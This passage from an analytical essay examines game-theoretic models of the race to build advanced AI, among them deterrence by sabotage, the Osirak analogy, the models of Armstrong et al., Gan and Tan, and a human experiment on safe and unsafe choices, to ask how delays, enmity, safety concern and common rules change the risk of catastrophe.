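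It is hard to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is such a bid, and that spies recognise 90% of these but wrongly suspect 10% of the others. About two out of three suspected projects would then be innocent. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a state can expect an attack if *any* rival thinks that state's project is too dangerous, so the most suspicious government would decide what everyone else may build.

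*Escalation.* The institute also thinks that mutual threats of sabotage carry a high risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate from spying to covert interference to open attacks. They also favour cyberattacks over bombs and want data centres built far from cities. These measures might limit the harm, but only if the victim agrees that losing a data centre is not an act of war. When sabotage is secret, a government may mistake it for an accident and not be deterred, or mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate.

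*Dispersed computing.* Training the best models takes many thousands of chips, usually in a few large data centres. If developers could spread the work across many places or use far fewer chips, rivals would find a project much harder to see and stop. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground to hide a project would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would be extremely expensive. This is a good reply about underground sites, but it doesn't address training spread across dozens of ordinary ones. They also hope that inspections could cover less centralised development.

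MAIM also conflicts with security. Projects have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but vulnerable enough for other states to spy on and disable. A company that kept foreign spies out of its systems would weaken the deterrent.

States might still sabotage an AI project, but these objections make a stable balance look less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, especially once smaller projects become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves regard the standoff as temporary and hope it will push governments towards verification.

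### The strike on Osirak

Researchers have closely studied what happened after Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Defenders of the strike regard it as a success because Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later.

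Scholars who have studied the Iraqi side are less convinced. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to divert material. He also cited an account that the Iraqi nuclear programme grew from about 400 people before the strike to 7,000 afterwards.

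Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources. Before the strike, she argues, Iraq was drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no determined programme to do so. Afterwards Saddam Hussein secretly started one. It relied mainly on enriching uranium, which outsiders found harder to detect than a reactor, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

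The strike therefore closed one route to a bomb and probably strengthened Iraq's resolve to take another. Nobody can know when Iraq would have had a bomb without the strike, so on balance it could have slowed the programme or sped it up. The Gulf War also complicates the defenders' argument, because the war and the inspections after it, rather than the strike, ended the programme.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Chinese companies are already working hard on advanced AI, so an attack might not increase their effort as sharply as Iraq's effort increased, and the companies would struggle to replace thousands of scarce chips. But an attack could persuade Beijing to merge China's separate projects into one secret state programme, which would be harder to watch and perhaps faster, and a delay of a few months would not be worth that.

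### What it does to the rival and to others

China has so far responded to American pressure mainly with protests and restrictions on American chips. Its commerce ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls, and China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses accusations of distillation to contain it, according to Tom's Hardware. Each new restriction also makes it easier for Chinese officials to believe that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back, and an agreed slowdown would need their cooperation. The United States could offer access to chips in return, but that access will be worth less as China's own chips improve.

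A delayed rival may become more careless. China's smaller AI companies lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more, according to Hindustan Times. If a company is also short of chips, safety tests are an obvious thing to cut. Even a small increase in risk could cancel the benefit of a short delay. In the earlier example, delaying Chinese projects by one month would do no good if it raised the chance that a Chinese winner causes a catastrophe from 40% to about 47%. For a three-month delay, the chance would have to reach about 70%.

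The delay may also fall on a project that would not have come first anyway. China's chance of winning is near 10%, so about nine times in ten, American measures against Chinese projects would slow a project that was not going to win. Such a delay still has some value if projects that finish later can do harm. For example, if Chinese models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability two months later, everyone else has two more months to fix their software.

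## How does the size of a lead affect safety?

Delaying a rival can also change how careful the leading project is. A company with a long lead can spend months on testing and still finish first, but a company with a rival close behind would lose the race by doing the same. The earlier calculations left out this effect because they used a fixed level of danger for each project.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand. Later models change some of its conclusions, but most build on it.

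### The model

There are *n* projects racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a project down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the project with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' AI does no harm.

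Each project values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*. A project with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each project's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Dropping all precautions raises a project's score by 1, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, the least capable project can beat the most capable one if it is reckless and the other is careful. If μ is 10, recklessness rarely changes who wins.

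If dropping all precautions would let a project finish a year sooner, a lead of 0.2 is equivalent to about two and a half months.

### Why a longer lead makes the leader safer

Suppose every project knows the capabilities of all the others, and let Δ now be the leader's lead over the next project. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer.

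If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to get ahead. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Overtaking pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

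A leader that sets its safety above Δ/*e* therefore loses the race. It has no reason to set it lower, since it already wins at Δ/*e* and less safety would only make its AI more dangerous. In equilibrium, its safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the follower's is 0.05. Overtaking would be worth 0.05 to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

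| What happens | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The follower loses 0.1 of capability | 0.3 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| The leader loses 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Both lose 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

Slowing both projects has no effect in this model because it leaves out whatever researchers might learn during the delay. Slowing only the leader makes the race more dangerous, but this depends on how the leader uses the time. If Anthropic spends its six-week delay on precautions, the delay counts in the model as a higher *s*; otherwise, Anthropic has only given up part of its lead.

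Slowing a follower can also improve safety only up to a point. When enmity is 0.8, a leader that is 0.8 ahead already takes every precaution, so a longer lead can't make it any safer.

Slowing a rival can also make it more hostile. In the model, the safety benefit disappears if enmity rises by the same proportion as the lead. A delay that lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would not improve safety if it also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75.

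### Adding safety concern

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. To include safety concern, suppose the follower values a disaster at −*d* instead of 0. This extension is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, but it takes only one more step of algebra.

Overtaking is now worth (*s* − Δ) − *d*(1 − *s* + Δ) to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* − *d*(1 − *s*). The two are equal when

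*s* = Δ(1 + *d*)/*e*.

Raising *d* from 0 to 0.5 increases the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.375, and so does slowing the follower by 0.1. Doing both increases it to 0.5625. The combined gain of 0.3125 is more than twice the 0.125 from either intervention alone, because each one multiplies the leader's safety by 1.5. A worried follower is less willing to take risks, so the leader can use more of its lead for precautions.

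The formula doesn't include the leader's own concern, because a more worried leader that went above the limit would lose to a follower that takes fewer precautions. A more concerned follower lets the leader take more precautions without losing.

Persuading the leader can still help. The model assumes that the leader already takes every precaution its lead allows, but a real company that underestimates the danger may take far fewer. Persuading the follower raises the limit on how safe the leader can be, but the leader may need persuading to reach that limit.

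How the two interventions compare depends on how close the race is. Slowing the follower by 0.1 always adds 0.125 to the leader's safety when enmity is 0.8, at least until safety reaches 1. Raising the follower's *d* from 0 to 0.5 adds half of whatever safety the leader already has:

| Lead | Leader's safety now | After slowing the follower by 0.1 | After raising *d* to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
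| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Slowing the follower improves safety more than raising its safety concern does when the race is close, but less when the leader is well ahead. When the developers are exactly tied, concern has no effect, because the slightest cut in precautions wins the race. This extreme result disappears once luck plays some part in who wins.

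*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a more general model and also finds that concern helps. A race between states becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average weight they give to avoiding a disaster rises. But a state that cares a lot about disasters takes fewer precautions when its rival cares little about them than when its rival cares as much as it does.

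### Which follower matters?

With more than two projects, slowing the second-place project stops helping once another project takes second place. Suppose A has a capability of 1.0, B has 0.8 and C has 0.75, and all have an enmity of 0.8. Slowing B by 0.1 puts C in second place, so A's lead grows only to 0.25 and its safety only to 0.3125, instead of the 0.375 it would reach without C. Raising B's concern to *d* = 0.5 also gives A a safety of 0.3125, because C is still unworried and would overtake A if A chose any more safety.

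American measures that slow Chinese projects may not give the leading American company more time for safety work, because the top American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. If the second American company is three months behind the leader and the best Chinese project is seven months behind, delaying the Chinese project still leaves the leader only three months ahead of its nearest rival. The delay does make a Chinese win less likely, which is a separate benefit.

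A more distant rival can set the limit if it is much more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues give every project the same enmity, but their argument also works when enmity varies between projects. The follower with the smallest ratio of distance to enmity then sets the limit. To do so, a project seven months behind would need more than 2.3 times the enmity of one three months behind. That is possible if Chinese developers dread an American victory and the American companies hardly mind losing to one another, but little is known about either attitude.

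### Fewer projects or less enmity?

Before anyone knows the capabilities, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so more projects mean a smaller average lead. If μ is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With μ = 0.5, this gives:

| Projects | Enmity | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

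Halving enmity lowers the risk three times as much as removing one of the three projects. Raising every project's concern, *d*, from 0 to 1 would have the same effect as halving enmity, because enmity is divided by 1 + *d*.

The advantage is smaller when capability matters more. With μ = 3, the risk for three projects with full enmity is 0.40. Removing one project lowers it to 0.30, while halving enmity instead lowers it to 0.22. Removing a project also matters less when there are many projects. With μ = 0.5 and full enmity, going from ten projects to nine lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point.

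These figures don't measure how hard each change would be to make. Two companies could merge in a year, while halving the enmity between the United States and China might take decades. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. A merger is especially attractive because it removes a competitor and gives former rivals a shared interest in success.

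### When knowing more raises the risk

The paper's most surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare the case in which everyone knows all the capabilities with two others.

In one case, no project knows any capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a project's chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the project gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because the AI it would have won with anyway, with probability 1/*n*, is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*).

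When each project knows only its own capability *x*, its safety is *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With three projects and full enmity, its safety is a third of its capability, so only weak projects take large risks.

For three projects, the average chances of disaster are:

| What projects know | μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 | μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | μ = 3, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0 |
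| Their own capability | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.250 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.398 |

Ignorance is safest in all three columns, because a project that can't tell whether it is close to winning has little reason to take risks. The order of the other two rows varies. When projects know only their own capability, the winner is likely to be reckless only if all of them are weak, which becomes very rare as μ grows. When they also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the second project is close, which is much more common.

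Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck weakens the case for secrecy. In their model, a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and *decisiveness* measures how much the chance improves. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners, so low decisiveness generally makes races safer. In one example with high enmity, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities if a score advantage of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning, and secrecy is safer if it gives more.

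Their historical cases suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union four. Better information might have prevented that rush. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the Americans that they had a close competitor, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Neither case is evidence about how many precautions each side took.

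Similarly, a company that demonstrates its model's dangerous capabilities may frighten its rivals into taking more care. But the demonstration also shows them how far ahead the company is, which can make them reckless if the lead is small.

### When the follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each project chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends. In a real race, a follower can catch up, and the leader can change its plans after an accident or learn to build the same system more safely. Newer models include some of these possibilities. Gan's model lets several companies choose how fast to do research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leader can pause.

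A race over several periods can reverse the rule that a longer lead is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. In one example, a state that is behind runs an 11% risk of disaster each time it deploys the best system it can build. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a 1% risk.

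A state that is far behind gives up and waits, but a state that is close enough to win with a crude system, and hostile enough to hate losing, deploys that system at once. The leader may then hurry too, to win before its rival causes a disaster. In that situation, an even race is safer than one with a clear leader.

Slowing a rival can be dangerous if the delay is the wrong length. A short delay may make a patient competitor desperate, while a long one may persuade it to stop trying. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make such a race safer by helping either the follower catch up or the leader pull further ahead. However, they prefer reducing enmity, which never increases risk in their model.

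Better safety research can also backfire there. With enmity of 0.3, states that face a risk above about 20% from their most powerful system wait or use a weaker one. If research lowers that risk to just below 17%, both deploy the powerful system at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Research has to lower the risk further to offset the increase in deployment. This is a reason to raise concern along with technical safety, since worried states are less likely to deploy the powerful system after only a small improvement.

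Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of their benefit.

### Do people race this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired, each playing a company in a race. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

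The winner of a race could still lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of earning nothing from the race. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points from each round.

Players who stick to one choice throughout can expect these points:

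| Own choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a 10% maximum risk, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, the best choice is to match the rival, as in Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction. But a player who chooses Unsafe once and then stays Safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, that player wins the whole prize with only about a 7% risk of losing it.

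Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. People who liked to gamble, judging by a separate task, didn't choose Unsafe more often either.

The researchers added the 10% group after the early results surprised them. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People therefore seem to have noticed the difference between a small risk and a large one, but not between a large risk and a larger one. If safety concern works the same way, a campaign may achieve more with a company that thinks the danger is small than with one that already takes it seriously.

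The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant chose it in the next round more than doubled. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

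The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead made them, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

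Even the copying is less certain than it first appears. In the preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn that they don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

People playing for £2 may also behave differently from executives with billions at stake. Replacing the human players with AI models would not solve this problem, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models play such races in more extreme ways than people do.

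The biggest difference from the race models is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts everyone. Participants had no reason to fear a rival's accident or to hold back for a rival's sake, so the experiment can't show whether a worried follower lets the leader be safer. The researchers also didn't slow either player down to see how the other would react.

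If the copying is real and also occurs between companies, persuading one company to be more careful could make its rivals more careful too. Slowing a company could have the opposite effect if it cuts corners to catch up and its rivals copy it.

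## Which lowers risk more when competitors respond?

When one company becomes safer or slower, its competitors may speed up or hold back in response, which can add to the benefit or offset part of it. Gan's November 2026 model quantifies this reaction. The main version has three equally capable and equally dangerous companies, so none starts with a lead it could use for safety.

### What a month of delay is worth to a company

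The race in the model starts when AI can do the programming for AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. It chooses a fixed share for capability research, while safety always gets 5%. If capability research gets half, the race takes 18 months.

Delay lowers the risk in Gan's main scenario, because the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to each model.

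A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. Otherwise, each keeps an ordinary business worth 1 unit, and one also wins commercial leadership, worth another 3. A head start improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month ahead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5.

If the three companies are level and one arrives a month later, its expected value falls by 0.25% because later income is worth less. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3 units, that is a loss of 0.05 units, or 2.5% of the company's expected value of 2 units (its own business plus a third of the prize). The total loss from waiting is therefore 2.75%.

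In return, its own AI becomes less dangerous. Let *V* be how much the danger falls if all three companies take a month longer. One company waiting alone achieves only a third of that reduction, so it waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, meaning *V* is at least 8.25%. Gan rounds this to 8.3% and calls it the *hurdle*.

The same steps work for any number of companies, *N*. Let *r* be the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. When the companies are level, a month's delay lowers one company's chance of the prize by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², which costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected value. It accepts the delay if

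*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the first term. The other 0.5 points come from the *hazard externality*, the danger that a company's speed creates for others and that the company therefore ignores. The second term comes from the *contest*, the part of a company's reward that depends on arriving before its rivals.

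These percentages refer to accumulated hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to *H* = 1.39. Reducing *H* by 0.083 lowers that chance by about two percentage points.

A *common rule* limits the speed of every company at once, so no company loses ground to the others and a month's delay reduces the danger at all three. The only remaining drawback of delay is discounting, so the companies together gain from any delay that reduces the danger by more than 0.25%. The threshold is 33 times as high when the companies are racing.

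### From hurdles to risk

The slower the companies already are, the less danger another month of delay removes. They therefore slow down until a further month would remove less than the hurdle. A lower hurdle means slower research and a safer race:

| What changes | Hurdle | Share for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
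| Every company puts 25% into safety | 8.3% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Two companies race instead of three | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Each company counts all the danger it causes | 2.8% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A campaign to raise safety concern could lead to the result in the second row or the fourth, depending on what it changes. If companies spend more on safety but want to win as much as before, the risk falls to 53.6%. It falls to 33% if each company also weighs the losses it might cause the other two. A law that made companies pay for those losses would work the same way.

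Gan's formula also gives the level of concern needed to match the other rows. Suppose the leaders of every company give the danger *w* times the weight that their own company's possible loss would justify, perhaps because they also care about people outside the industry. The hurdle then becomes 8.25%/*w*. With *w* = 1.65, it is 5.0%, the same as in a race between two companies, so raising concern by about two thirds at all three companies would reduce risk as much as removing one of them. Matching a race without a prize for speed would require *w* = 11, and matching the common rule *w* = 33.

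An increase of two thirds seems achievable, since the people running these companies would lose much more in a catastrophe than the value of their shares. But some of them may already take those losses into account, and the calculation holds only if all three change.

### Why extra safety makes companies race faster

When companies know more about safety, there is less danger ahead, so another month of delay removes less of it. That reduction is no longer enough for the companies to accept the delay, so they speed up.

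If every company doubles its safety share from 5 to 10%, capability research rises from 50 to 59% of computing power and the risk falls only to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, companies put all the rest of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 53.6%. If capability research had stayed at 50%, the model's equations would give a risk of about 46%, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Companies also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% gain in its productivity would lower the risk to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the companies reacted.

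The reaction is probably smaller in reality. Gan leaves out revenue from customers, which helps to buy chips. A company that put 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into capability research would have none left to serve those customers. The model also assumes that extra safety effort uses resources that would otherwise serve customers. A company that instead moves staff from capability research to safety, as Anthropic did, slows down as it becomes safer.

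The White House Accord lets companies choose their speed, so in the model its audits can reduce risk only by improving safety work.

### Holding back one company

If one company slows down and the other two are free to react, the risk changes much less than if all three slow down:

| The company cuts capability research to | Rivals' share | Risk if only one company cuts | Risk if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
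| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one company adopts a limit alone, it achieves 27 to 30% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three companies, mainly because the other two cause two thirds of the danger. Even if one company stopped almost completely and its rivals ignored it, the risk would still be about 61%.

The rivals' reaction lowers this to 57%. With one company no longer competing, each of the others has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and takes a little more care. Gan finds that, with three companies, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than three times as valuable as an ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is less. In the main scenario it is exactly three times as valuable, so a very small cut has no effect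 on them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about leading by example. Their model predicts that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals will slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it later abandoned, was not a convincing commitment.

The first row of the table can also be used to estimate roughly how much slowing a rival from outside lowers risk. In Gan's model, taking away four fifths of a company's chips has the same effect as cutting its capability research from 50% to 10%, a delay of about ten months. The risk falls by 7 percentage points, almost as much as if all three companies doubled their safety share. The company could recover some of the lost time by moving chips from serving customers to research.

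In Gan's model, slowing a rival helps because the slowed company learns more about safety before each step, which makes its own AI less dangerous. This differs from the earlier formula, where delaying an equally dangerous project did nothing. The model may overstate this benefit for chip controls, because Gan assumes that safety research depends on the share of computing power it receives, not the amount.

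A promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold by itself, since each would gain by speeding up again. Gan finds that they could remove this incentive without a rule if every company published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would make everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own, so the companies would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. But a company could publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. American companies currently guard their discoveries, which slows Chinese projects but also preserves the reward for being ahead.

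### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The discount rate and the size of the prize are assumptions. Gan chose κ so that the companies would put half their computing power into capability research, as the scenario already assumed. Because the strength of the contest was set to match a race of that speed, the model is not separate evidence that real companies value the prize so highly.

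The order in which the causes of the race disappear also matters, because a company that counts only a third of the danger it causes behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. If the prize for speed goes first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the distance to the risk under the common rule. If the companies first learn to count all the danger they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of that distance. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the distance.

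Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100. The reported shares imply these risks:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts all the danger it causes | 33% | about 8% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| A common rule | 6% | 4% |

Making companies count the danger now lowers risk slightly more than removing the prize does, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous should therefore worry more about the prize, while someone with a moderate estimate of the danger should pay at least as much attention to what companies ignore. Matching the common rule would also take less concern, with *w* = 6.9 instead of 33.

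The 6% risk under a common rule is the least realistic figure. Companies would have to almost stop capability research to reach it, and the race would last more than four years longer. If a rule may delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the best one gives a risk of 47%, only a little lower than the risk with three companies at a 25% safety share or with two companies racing. The model also leaves out foreign projects, and a Chinese developer seven months behind could overtake the American companies long before such a rule ended.

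All these results assume that researchers learn enough during a delay. If they learned nothing, even companies bound by a common rule would not slow down. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, racing companies would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 89%.

The length of the race matters less. If the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes companies choose exactly 50%. With κ kept at 7.5%, Gan still finds that removing the prize first closes 91 to 92% of the distance to the common rule for races of 9 to 36 months. When Gan varies the other assumptions one at a time, that share ranges from 69 to 96%.

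The comparisons therefore deserve more trust than the percentages. One company acting alone lowers risk much less than a rule that applies to all companies, and extra safety spending loses part of its effect when companies want to win as much as before. The claim that the prize matters more than the danger that companies ignore is weaker, because it doesn't hold at the lower level of risk.

### How many competitors?

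Each company races harder when there are more companies, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller part of the total danger. Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With four, every company puts everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research, and the risk reaches 81%.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, two companies slow down less, to about 35% capability research, but there is one fewer source of danger. Gan's formulas then give a risk of about 56%, close to the 53% in the first version. A fourth company would slow the others slightly, but the total risk would still rise.

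Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding companies raises the risk, but they assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model each new company adds its own chips. Each company divides its share of the pool between speed and safety. As more companies share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

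Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from developing human-level AI. When there are more firms than that, they expect to lose on average but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but it makes a disaster less likely only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, it makes a disaster more likely. One plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain spends part of the extra resources on protecting that gain, while a firm in a crowded race spends them on getting ahead.

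A limit on every company's chips could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The result concerns the resources of all firms together, so it doesn't show what happens when a government restricts only its rivals' chips. Even to apply it to a general limit, an official would have to know whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number.

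A new competitor can also make the race safer if it is careful enough. The economists find that a public project putting safety ahead of speed could make private companies more cautious.

### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that convincing firms of the danger may be useless if they race even when they expect to lose.

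Suppose two projects are ready to launch. A project loses 1 unit by launching. The first to launch wins a prize of 5 if its AI is safe, and the other gets nothing. The AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't, it causes a catastrophe and each side loses 20. The expected value of launching first is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1, and the expected value of letting the rival launch is −0.2 × 20 = −4. A project therefore expects to lose by launching first, but it expects to lose 3 units more by waiting.

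Now suppose both sides become twice as worried and value a catastrophe at −40. Launching is worth −5 and waiting −8, so launching is still better by 3.

In general, let *s* be the chance that the AI is safe, *G* the prize, *C* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of launching. The two choices are worth:

- launching first: *sG* − (1 − *s*)*C* − *I*
- letting the rival launch: −(1 − *s*)*C*

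The difference is *sG* − *I*, which doesn't depend on *C*, the cost of a catastrophe. A project launches when the prize is larger than *I*/*s*, or 1.25 in the example. But launching is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − *s*)*C*)/*s*, or 6.25. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". Doubling *C* raises the upper end of this range to 11.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged. Greater concern therefore widens the range in which projects launch against their own interest, without stopping any launches.

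*C* cancels on the assumption that, if this project waits, its rival launches an equally dangerous AI at the same moment, so waiting changes who launches but not the chance of a catastrophe. Let *f* be the chance of a catastrophe if a project goes ahead and *g* the chance if it holds back. The catastrophe contributes *C*(*g* − *f*) to the advantage of going ahead, so greater concern favors holding back if *f* is larger and going ahead if *g* is larger.

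Tan's main model sets *f* and *g* equal, and concern has no effect. In Gan's model, *f* is larger than *g* because every company's AI can cause a catastrophe and a company that slows down makes its own AI safer. Each increase in concern then makes restraint more attractive, even if rivals continue.

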